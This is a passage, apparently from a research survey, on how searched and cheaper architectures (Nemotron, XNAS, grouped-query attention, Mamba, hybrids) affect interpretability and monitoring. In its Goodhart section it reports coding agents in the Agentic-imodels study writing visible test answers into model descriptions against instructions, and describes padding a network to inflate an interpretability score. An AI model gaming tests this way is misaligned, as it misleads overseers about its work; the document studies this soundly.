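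The agents could change how the attention layer stores, updates and reads its memory. They could not change the number of layers, the width of the residual stream or the feedforward network (MLP). The researchers probably fixed these to make comparisons fair, but the restriction also helps anyone who wants to interpret the result. Probes and sparse autoencoders that read the residual stream could still be applied, because the stream keeps its usual form. Methods that depend on the details of attention, such as tracing which earlier token a head copied from, would need more work.

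### NVIDIA's searched language models

The chip maker NVIDIA has used search to modify the architecture of language models that it then released to the public. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started from an existing model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and searched for a version that behaves almost the same but takes less computation to run. The model has 80 layers. In each layer, the search can choose among six versions of the attention part and nine of the MLP part, and for either part it can choose a much smaller version or remove the part entirely. This gives 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

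Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these, so Puzzle works layer by layer. It trains each alternative part separately to imitate the original. It then puts one replacement at a time into the full model and measures how much the model gets worse, for instance by how far its predictions of the next token shift. Finally, a standard optimisation program picks one option for each layer so as to

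maximise the sum of the quality scores, subject to limits on memory, speed and response time.

The procedure assumes that the effects of the replacements roughly add up. A final round of training helps the chosen parts work together. The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, generates text 2.17 times as fast as its parent and keeps 98.4% of the parent's benchmark accuracy. Its structure is irregular, with attention or MLP parts reduced in many layers and missing in others.

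This irregularity probably makes the new model harder to interpret, because much of what researchers know about transformers depends on every layer having the same form. A circuit that ran through an attention layer in the parent must work differently if the search removed that layer. But Puzzle's final round of training rewards the new model for keeping both its predictions and its activations after each layer similar to the parent's. Probes fitted to the parent might still work to some extent on the new model, although Bercovich and colleagues did not test this. The layer-by-layer scores are also useful because they indicate which parts of the parent matter most to its predictions.

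NVIDIA has since applied the method to models that reason in writing. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) reports a search on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one setting, the search replaced 8 of the 18 layers that attend to all the preceding text with layers that attend only to a limited window. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, compressed a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs (experts). They reduced the number of experts used per token from 22 in every mixture-of-experts layer to between 4 and 18, depending on the layer. To account for interactions between layers, they compressed the model in three stages and measured the scores again at each stage.

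Since these models learn to imitate their parent models' predictions, their written reasoning probably reads much like that of the parent models, and a monitor might find it just as easy to follow. But nobody has established whether the text is still as closely tied to the computation that produces the answer, now that the computation has changed.

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a trained model but uses a different method. It freezes the MLP weights and searches only over attention. The search determines which layers should keep full attention, selects a linear-attention block for the others, and then designs a new block. The finished models match or exceed the accuracy of leading efficient models and run 21 to 47 times as fast as one of them, Qwen3-1.7B. Freezing the MLPs reduces the compute needed for the search. Some of what researchers know about how the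 original model retrieves stored facts may also still apply to the new one.

The goal can also be part of the training itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search for a model that fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A small trainable component selects the architecture, and its training minimises

distillation loss + λ × budget loss

The first term measures how poorly the smaller model imitates its parent, the second measures how far it misses the target size, and λ sets the balance between them. NVIDIA's searches compare architectures on accuracy or resemblance to a parent, size, speed and memory. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), for example, reports separate searches for low response time and for the best use of a given number of weights. A computer can measure all of these quantities repeatedly with little computation, and the same would have to be true of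 a measure of interpretability before anyone could add it to such a formula.

### The missing comparison

No study among the sources consulted directly compares the interpretability of searched and hand-designed networks, which is the central gap in the evidence. Shu and colleagues measured how quickly searched networks train and how accurate they become, Pang and colleagues measured their security, and the language-model projects measured accuracy and cost. The survey by Barez and colleagues has no section on networks found by search, but it lists the transfer of interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

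Some papers on "interpretable" architecture search try to make the search easier to understand, rather than the networks it produces. In *Disentangled Neural Architecture Search* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), each candidate design is represented by a list of numbers, some of which each control one recognisable feature, such as the operation in the third layer or the number of layers. A person can see which features go with high accuracy and concentrate the search on designs that have them. The resulting networks are ordinary image classifiers, and the paper does not examine what their units respond to.

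Researchers could test directly whether the search makes networks harder to interpret. For image classifiers, they could take the cells that a search selected and random cells from the same search space, train both to the same accuracy, and apply the automated test of unit interpretability that Zimmermann and colleagues used on 835 networks. The random cells are needed because a difference between the selected cells and ResNet could come from the search space rather than the search. For language models, Xu and colleagues released all 105 of their architectures, and NVIDIA released Nemotron-51B, whose parent, a Llama model, is also openly available. Nemotron-51B is smaller than its parent, so a fair test would also need a version of the parent cut down evenly to the same size. If probes and sparse autoencoders worked as well on Nemotron-51B as on that version, the search itself would have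 done little harm to interpretability.

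## XNAS: architecture search with interpretability as a second goal

Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs proposed an interpretability score for image classifiers in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (2021, revised 2023). A computer can calculate the score for every candidate network. They also built XNAS (explainable neural architecture search), which looks for networks with both high accuracy and a high interpretability score.

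### The introspectability score

The score, called introspectability, measures how differently a network responds to different classes of image. To compute it, a program runs all the validation images of one class through the network, records the activations in every layer, and joins them into one long list per image. The average of these lists is the class's mean activation vector. The program then compares the classes in pairs:

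introspectability = the average of D(Φ̄(c), Φ̄(k)) over all pairs of classes c and k

Here Φ̄(c) is the mean vector for class c, and D is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose a network has only two units, whose average activations are (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs. The cosine is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 10 = 0.6, so the distance is 0.4.

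A second version uses WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. It multiplies each distance by the similarity of the two class names:

similarity = 1 ÷ (number of steps between the names in WordNet + 1)

It then divides the result by the average similarity, which keeps the two versions on a comparable scale. Two dog breeds that are two steps apart have a similarity of 1/3, while a dog and a teapot that are nine steps apart have a similarity of 1/10. Carmichael and colleagues wanted to penalise a network for responding alike to dissimilar classes but not to similar ones. The formula as printed does the opposite, because it gives the most weight to the distances between similar classes.

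### How the search works

With two goals, there is usually no single best network. Consider four invented candidates:

| Network | Accuracy | Introspectability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.10 |
| B | 86% | 0.30 |
| C | 84% | 0.25 |
| D | 75% | 0.50 |

B beats C on both goals, so there is no reason to choose C. No candidate beats A, B or D on both, so these three form the Pareto front. A person can then decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. The alternative is to add the two scores using weights, but someone has to choose the weights in advance. Carmichael and colleagues also note that such searches tend to find networks in only a small region of the front.

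XNAS searches for a single cell with six connections. Each can be one of two sizes of convolution, an average pooling step (which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood), a plain copy, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, of which 6,466 have a different structure. The search uses an established evolutionary method called NSGA-II:

1. Choose 64 cells at random.
2. Train a network built from each cell, then measure its validation accuracy and introspectability.
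3. Rank the networks. Those on the Pareto front come first. Set them aside, and the front of the remaining networks comes next, and so on.
4. Select parents by comparing networks in pairs and favouring the better-ranked one. Mix the cells of two parents, then change each connection with a probability of one in six. Reject any cell that repeats an earlier one or disconnects the input from the output.
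5. Train and measure the offspring, and keep the best-ranked networks. If there is room for only some networks of a given rank, prefer those least like the others, so that the whole range of trade-offs survives.
6. Repeat from step 3.

### Results on three sets of images

Carmichael and colleagues ran XNAS on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels). They also ran a search that optimized only accuracy. For ImageNet-16-120 they used the WordNet version of the score.

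| Dataset | Goal of the search | Highest accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 | 0.237 |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 | 0.293 |
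| ImageNet-16-120 | accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 | 0.111 |

Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. It is the area that the front encloses above the accuracy of random guessing on a plot of accuracy against introspectability. With ten classes, random guessing is 10% accurate, so the hypervolume for the four invented networks would be 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.362.

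The second goal made the most difference on CIFAR-10, where the highest introspectability rose from 0.328 to 0.552 and the highest accuracy did not fall. But the most introspectable network and the most accurate one are at opposite ends of the front, and median accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points. On ImageNet-16-120, the hardest of the three tasks, the highest introspectability barely changed. Carmichael and colleagues plot the fronts without listing each network's scores, so the exact loss in accuracy for a given gain in introspectability is unclear.

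They conclude that accuracy and introspectability trade off against each other, more strongly on harder tasks. They observe that this seems to contradict Rudin's view that the trade-off is a myth, but note that they compared networks from a single search space, whereas Rudin compares different kinds of model. An interpretable model of another kind might still match the accuracy of the best of these networks.

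The networks in the table have low accuracy partly because the search kept them small and, on CIFAR-10, trained them for only 12 passes through the data. When the researchers made the most accurate CIFAR-10 network four times as wide and trained it for 200 passes, its error fell to 4.45%. Three earlier searches that considered both accuracy and the computation or power a network needs had reached errors of 3.85% to 4.36%.

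### Patterns along the front and tests of debugging

On all three tasks, the more accurate networks on the front had more convolutions and fewer pooling steps than the more introspectable ones. Pooling has no weights to train, so the more introspectable networks also had fewer weights and trained faster. They also had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from network size, and comparing networks of equal size would help show how much.

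Carmichael and colleagues also tested whether the mean activation vectors help people find errors. A classifier normally gives a probability for its chosen class, which users treat as its confidence. The researchers instead computed confidence from how close an image's activations are to the mean vector of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this predicted accuracy better than the usual probability did, but only for networks with introspectability above about 0.18. The median network from the accuracy-only search was well below that level, and the median from XNAS was slightly above it.

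The researchers then gave 20% of the images wrong labels and looked for the mislabeled images among those with the lowest confidence. When they checked the lowest fifth, the detection rate was about 20% higher with high-introspectability networks. Discarding low-confidence predictions also improved the accuracy of these networks more than that of the others, though they had more mistakes to discard.

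The distances between classes' mean vectors also indicated which classes a network confused. The correlation between closeness and confusion was 0.85 for high-introspectability networks and 0.59 for low-introspectability ones. In one network, the two closest mean vectors were those for cats and dogs, which it often confused. Five more passes of training, with a strong penalty for closeness between the two, reduced the confusion with little effect on overall accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better at finding such faults than at fixing them.

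These results could help someone who maintains a classifier. But a program can run each test using the same kind of distance that the search rewarded, and no person had to explain or predict what a network would do.

### What other searches have meant by "interpretable"

Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, searched for networks that read DNA and RNA sequences. Proteins often bind to short recurring patterns in these sequences, called motifs, many of which biologists already know. The researchers treated a network as interpretable if the filters in its first layer resembled known motifs. Their search, BioNAS, maximised

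reward = −(L + λ × K)

where L is the validation loss, K is the average distance from each known motif to the filter that matches it best, and λ sets the importance of K. In a test with 216 possible architectures, values of λ from 0.1 to 1 gave networks that predicted well and had recognisable filters. With a tiny λ, the search preferred filters 14 letters wide. With a very large one it preferred 20, probably because a wider filter can hold a complete motif.

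To check whether the score rewarded more than resemblance to the supplied motifs, the researchers then simulated sequences with three motifs but included only two in K. The architectures the search selected also learned the omitted motif more clearly than other architectures with the same validation loss. This was true whichever motif they left out.

Zhang, Lamson and colleagues later searched for networks that predict the rates of reactions involving the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 (*Interpretable neural architecture search and transfer learning*, 2023). They considered a network interpretable if it described the reaction in terms biochemists already use.

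Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, describe a search for models of tabular data that minimises prediction error along with three counts: the features a model uses, the pairs of features that interact, and the features whose effect changes direction. Higher counts make a model harder to summarise. They tested the search on collections of decision trees, not neural networks. In one task, predicting high-ozone days from 72 weather measurements, a model tuned only for performance scored 0.915 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and used all 72 features and every possible interaction. The search found one model that scored 0.906 with 31 features and about 15% of the interactions, and another that scored 0.878 with five features and no interactions.

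A person can check a motif or a list of five features directly, but it is harder to check a distance between averages of thousands of activations. Schneider and colleagues still warn that a model with low counts can be complex, and that experts need to check whether its structure makes sense.

Other work, including a study by Zheng and colleagues, makes the search interpretable but not the resulting network. Their search needed less than a thirteenth of the computation used by the methods they compared it with. *CARL* (2025) uses an interpretable model to predict how well a candidate network will perform. *Bi-NAS* (2026) applies architecture search to systems that explain recommendations to their users, but a network can produce a helpful explanation even when its own workings are hard to understand.

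### Whether separating classes helps a person understand a network

Introspectability measures how differently a network activates for different classes, but it doesn't show what any part of the network computes. Bau and colleagues removed most of the concept detectors in an AlexNet layer by applying a random rotation to it. That rotation would leave the layer's introspectability unchanged, because rotations preserve the angles between vectors.

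The score can even favour the less understandable of two networks. Suppose one network uses the same fur detector for cats, dogs and bears, while another has learned a separate, unnameable pattern for each animal. The first network is easier to explain, but it would probably score lower because its three classes share a unit. Carmichael and colleagues also found that some candidates had high introspectability but predicted no better than chance.

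Because the score joins the activations of all layers into one list, layers with more activations can count for more. For CIFAR-10 images, a layer near the input contributes 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values, and a layer after the first reduction in image size contributes half as many. The score may therefore depend heavily on layers far from the output.

The researchers have become more cautious about who benefits. The abstract in *New Repo*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's notice of the code release, refers to architectures that "humans" can comprehend better. The revised abstract changes this to "domain experts", though no people took part in the experiments.

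Using several measures would make it harder for a network to score well by accident. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares, across eight architectures, 13 methods for estimating how much each part of an image contributed to a classification. Rankings of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, and one standard measure of faithfulness barely distinguished between the methods. A search using a single measure could therefore favour an architecture that happens to score well on it rather than one that people understand.

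### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the real goal. The damage is very weak if the gap follows a normal distribution. If enormous gaps are more common than enormous values of the goal, higher scores among the top candidates go with worse results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes an intermediate case, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal fades to zero and further optimisation achieves nothing.

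The goal of interpretability is for a person to understand the network, and a score such as introspectability is a proxy for that understanding. The best-scoring network out of ten may well be fairly understandable, but the best out of ten billion may be the one whose score is most misleading. Carmichael and colleagues did not measure human understanding, so we cannot tell from their results how large the gap between score and understanding is or how it varies across networks.

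They do describe a way to cheat. A designer could add blocks after the final layer and have the network ignore their output. The activations in these blocks could differ sharply between classes, which would raise introspectability without changing any prediction. XNAS can't add such blocks because it changes only the cell, but a system like ASI-Arch could, because its language models write the code.

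*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating of this kind in a search where coding agents wrote the models. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrote a program that predicts a number from a table of data, trying to improve both its predictions on 65 datasets and its interpretability score. The score came from tests in which a language model read a printed description of the trained program and answered questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given input. The agents could see 43 of these tests, and the researchers held back another 157.

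One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as the best conventional model in the comparison and passed 71% of the held-back tests, compared with 17% for the conventional model. But some other models did much better on the 43 visible tests than on the held-back ones. The researchers inspected these models and found that many included the answers to the visible tests in their descriptions, although the agents' instructions prohibited this.

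The held-back tests exposed that trick, but they can miss subtler problems. HingeEBM's description shows a single straight-line effect for some features, but the model predicts with a more precise formula. A reader can answer many questions correctly without seeing how the model computes its predictions. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people would understand.

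Researchers could have people test a few networks from each end of a Pareto front. The human test that Zimmermann and colleagues used took about 2,500 judgements per network, which is manageable for a few networks but far too many for every candidate in a search. If participants did no better on the high-introspectability networks, researchers would have good reason to stop using the introspectability score. Developers can also optimise less aggressively, by choosing a network from the middle of the front or by setting a minimum score instead of pursuing the highest one.

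### Computing the score for large models

Measuring introspectability after training takes fairly little compute. It requires one run through the validation data, a running average for each class, and a comparison of each pair of classes. There are 45 pairs for 10 classes and 499,500 for 1,000. But when Carmichael and colleagues added the score to the training objective, training became several orders of magnitude slower, although the highest introspectability on CIFAR-10 reached 0.654.

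In a search for a large language model's architecture, training the candidates would be the main expense. Carmichael and colleagues suggest letting candidates share weights so that each needs less training. Developers could also search among small models, as ASI-Arch did, but they would then need to check that the candidates rank the same way at full size.

It is also unclear what would replace the image classes for language models. If each possible next token were a class, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give about five billion pairs. Developers could sample the pairs, but this would show only whether the model separates its next words, which reveals little about how it plans or reasons. They could instead compare activations for honest and deceptive answers, or for different topics, but then the score would cover only the distinctions they had thought to include. Singh and colleagues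 used language models to design and examine candidates, but those candidates were small programs for tabular data. A similar search over language models would need to test whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its internals, and a printed description short enough to read would not contain those internals.

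## Grouped-query attention and Mamba: cheaper replacements for standard attention

Developers of language models also change architectures to save money. Attention is an obvious target because a transformer stores data about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several attention heads share the same stored data. Mamba goes further and replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. Researchers studied the effects on interpretability only after developers had adopted both.

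### Sharing keys and values between heads

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then collects the values of those that match. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V):

output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ ÷ √d) Vᵢ

Here d is the length of a query, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this memory by giving each group of heads a single set of keys and values:

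output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ ÷ √d) V_g, where g is the group that contains head i

For example, each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 query heads but only four key-value heads. Seven query heads share each key-value head, so the model stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would with standard attention. The seven query heads can still attend to different tokens, but they collect the same kind of information from them.

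### Counting the heads that a task needs

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries. The models ranged from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Each had three tasks:

- Names: complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".
- Repeated sequences: after random tokens that include A followed by B, see A again and predict B.
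- Facts: complete prompts such as "The capital of France is".

For each task, Venkatesh disabled one head at a time to measure how much the model depended on it, then disabled heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, until performance had dropped by 80%. The table shows how many heads this took. The last column covers only facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
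|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or two heads, compared with tens to hundreds in standard attention, and that the type of attention affects this concentration more than model size does. If so, a change that developers made to save memory has also made large models easier to study.

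The results are less uniform than this summary implies. The contrast is large for facts but small for names, and two of the Qwen models needed six removals on repeated sequences. Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-sequence task, so its count there means little. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, Pythia-6.9B needed only four removals, not 93. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper reports one removal in its results table but eight in its text.

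### Why the counts are hard to compare

The Pythia and Qwen counts use different units. Disabling a head in Pythia removes only that head, but disabling one in Qwen removes a key-value head and every query head in its group. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring heads on the names task all belong to one group, so disabling them one at a time is largely the same removal counted five times.

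Comparing the share of heads removed roughly corrects for the models' different head counts. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of two key-value heads, or 56. On shared facts, Pythia lost 50 of 384 heads (13%) and Qwen lost one of 56 (1.8%), a sevenfold difference in share compared with fiftyfold in the raw counts. On repeated sequences, Pythia lost 22 of 384 (5.7%) and Qwen lost up to six of 56 (10.7%), so Qwen may have lost the larger share.

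The families also differ in training data, training methods and how they split text into tokens. For the factual prompts, Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. With only two families, any of these differences could explain the result.

Models with the same attention design can have different circuits, too. GPT-2 and Pythia both use standard attention, but earlier researchers found that they use different circuits to complete sentences with names. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) confirmed this with a score that is high when two models' internal representations are hard to tell apart. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two.

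Venkatesh acknowledges that only a pair of models trained identically except for their attention could settle the question. Developers already train such pairs, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, and could look for circuits in both models with modest extra effort.

### Whether a concentrated circuit is easier to understand

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. All later layers depend on the first one, so disabling part of it may damage everything the model does. As a control on the names task, Venkatesh disabled random heads in the middle layers, which did no harm. But this doesn't show that the first-layer head is specific to names. A better control would be to disable the same head and test the model on unrelated text.

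Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, show that the effect of removing early layers can be misleading. They tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on looking up a word in a short list. Removing the first block of three layers reduced accuracy to zero, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 10.6 to about 60,000, so the model had stopped working altogether. Replacing the block with a simple linear transformation of each token returned accuracy to 100%, which shows that the task needed the block only to preserve each token's identity.

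Removing components can also fail to reveal which ones matter. Disabling a later block in the same model left accuracy at 100%, because other layers compensated. But copying that block's output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another made the model give the first prompt's answer in 99% of cases. The high counts for Pythia could therefore mean that it has many backup heads, even if the main computation is simple.

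Venkatesh also found that the most important Qwen head stayed the same for easier and harder facts, while Pythia's changed. This stability would help anyone building a monitor around a circuit, because the circuit would behave consistently across inputs. But a head involved in everything the model does would also be stable, and monitoring it would reveal little. This objection applies less to the repeated-sequence results, because in the larger Qwen models the heads that attend to the earlier copy are mostly in the middle layers.

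Correctly locating a bottleneck narrows the search, but researchers still have to work out what the head reads, what it writes and why the result is the right answer. The study gives weak evidence that grouped queries make circuits easier to find and no evidence that they make models harder to interpret.

### How Mamba carries information

Mamba, released in December 2023, belongs to a class called state-space models. Each layer keeps a list of numbers, the state, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text, and updates it at every token:

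hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state, yₜ is the output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of Aₜ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state to keep. Bₜ controls what the layer writes to the state, Cₜ controls what it reads, and D passes some of the input straight through. Suppose one entry of the state is 4 and the new token adds 1. If the matching entry of Aₜ is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 4 + 1 = 4.6, but if it is 0.1, the new value is only 1.4 because most of the old value is lost. Mamba computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current input, so some tokens can largely overwrite the state while others barely change it.

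Before this update, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Afterwards, a gate scales the result, and the layer adds it to the residual stream, as a transformer layer does. Mamba has no separate attention and MLP parts.

A transformer stores each earlier token's keys and values separately, and its attention weights show how much an attention head took from each token. Mamba adds the tokens' contributions together in a shared state, so someone who records that state can't simply look up which token a number came from.

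### Tools that worked with little change

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another model with a fixed-size state. Their main comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data, so it is a fairer test of architecture than the comparison between Pythia and Qwen.

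The first tool, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Researchers make the vector by subtracting the average activations for answers that don't show a behaviour from the average for answers that do. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in the transformer, and several behaviours hardly changed in either model. Paulo and colleagues also made vectors for the recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have. In RWKV, adding a "use French" vector to the state once, just before the response, produced a story in French.

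The second tool, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Researchers fit a linear transformation for each layer so that the model's usual output step can turn that layer's activations into a prediction. In Mamba, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. The early layers mostly predicted the input token itself, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba's use of the same word vectors for input and output.

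The third test, which used probes, is the closest to oversight. The researchers trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard probe (logistic regression) averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. But detectors that used the same type of probe to flag unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba, at 0.79 compared with 0.84 on the transformer. Neither architecture has a clear advantage, and on some arithmetic tasks the probes scored close to 0.5 on both.

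These tools need little more than a residual stream, which Mamba has. Locating stored facts required more adaptation. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran a model on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and again with Pelé's name in its place. They then copied single activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the original answer returned:

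effect = (probability after copying − probability without copying) ÷ (original probability − probability without copying)

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.80 for Jordan, 0.10 for Pelé and 0.45 after copying, the effect is (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.5. Across 400 facts, activations had large effects in the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern.

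Sharma and colleagues could also change a stored fact by editing one weight matrix, as others had done in transformers. The transformer edits target the MLP, which Mamba lacks, so they tried three other matrices. Editing the one that produces each layer's output worked best. However, they found no component of Mamba that specialises in recalling facts when processing the name, as the MLP does in transformers.

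### Matching features between architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Universality* whether Mamba and transformers learn the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations best matched its own over a million tokens.

The average correlation was 0.74. This is hard to interpret alone, because two copies of one architecture don't learn identical features either. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same model. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same one. The researchers found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons.

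The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features, which are probably more important for understanding reasoning or deception, matched less well. Both models were also very small. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic difference between the features of Mamba and Pythia, but its models had only 130 and 70 million parameters.

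### What researchers had to rebuild

Circuit analysis needed the most new work. In a transformer, researchers can block one head from passing information from one chosen token to another and see whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues could not do this in Mamba, because the convolution and the nonlinear step after it mix neighbouring tokens before the information reaches the state. Instead, they blocked a token's information from reaching any later token. The results resembled those for transformers, but this cruder method couldn't show whether the last token of the prompt has a special role.

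In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes sentences with names. They used MambaLens, a software library for reading and replacing activations inside Mamba. Layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck, and they could make the model output a different name by editing the representations there. They then used an automated method to find a small set of connections sufficient for the task, though such methods don't explain what each component does.

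They also found that the convolution in layer 39 moves information about a name to the token after it. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift when they traced how Mamba continues repeated sequences. Mamba uses essentially the same algorithm that two attention heads carry out in a transformer, but it stores the information one token later, and neither group knows why. A researcher who looked only at the name itself, as one might in a transformer, could miss that information.

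### Hybrid models in 2026

Models with a fixed-size state are poor at retrieving exact details from earlier text. Many recent open models, including Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, therefore combine many layers that have a fixed-size state with a few attention layers. An observer of these hybrids has to understand both kinds of layer and how they work together.

Zeng and colleagues traced this interaction in the lookup task. In Qwen3.5-9B, attention finds the requested word in the list, but the block of fixed-state layers just before it determines what the attention looks for. Copying that block's state from another prompt changed the answer in 99% of cases.

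The mechanism appears in more than one model, even though Granite uses Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5 uses a different design called Gated DeltaNet. Granite's 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on the task without the two blocks that direct its attention, but 94% when the corresponding Qwen block replaced them, connected by linear transformations. Some of what researchers learn about one hybrid may therefore apply to others.

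How the models controlled the lookup still depended on their size. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block directed it. In the 27-billion-parameter model and a slightly larger mixture-of-experts model, several blocks did so together, and changing any one of them did not redirect the answer. Venkatesh's conclusion that architecture matters more than size may not hold for hybrids.

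In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied two-step questions. For example, a model told that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden must identify Alice before it can say where the ball is. They copied the activations at the last token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. The model would give Alice's location from the first story if the activations carried the finished answer, and her location from the second if they carried her name. Just before the main attention layer for this task, the activations mostly carried the name. In hybrids, the fixed-state layers bring the name to that layer, which uses it to find the place. Only four of Nemotron-H's 52 layers are attention layers, but they did about 95% of this conversion from name to place on one task.

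Some retrieval happens after the last of those four layers, so an observer who watched only them would miss it. When Kale and colleagues put a different fact into the memory of the later fixed-state layers, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of the seven hybrids they tested. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids did this. The experiments also revealed a problem with probes, which could still read the name in all twelve models tested after the attention layer had used it, even where the name no longer affected the answer.

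### Delay or lasting loss

A new architecture only delays interpretability research if researchers can eventually answer the same questions about it as precisely as they could for earlier architectures, and with similar effort. The setback is lasting if the answers remain less precise or much harder to get.

Much of the loss in interpretability with Mamba was a delay while research caught up. Studies of steering, probes and stored facts appeared about four months after its release, the first circuit study after seven months, and the comparison of features after ten. Research on hybrids took somewhat longer. Granite 4.0 came out in October 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and the two studies of how their layers work together followed in September and November 2026. All of this work covers narrow tasks in models much smaller than the leading ones, so a full safety analysis would take longer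 to arrive.

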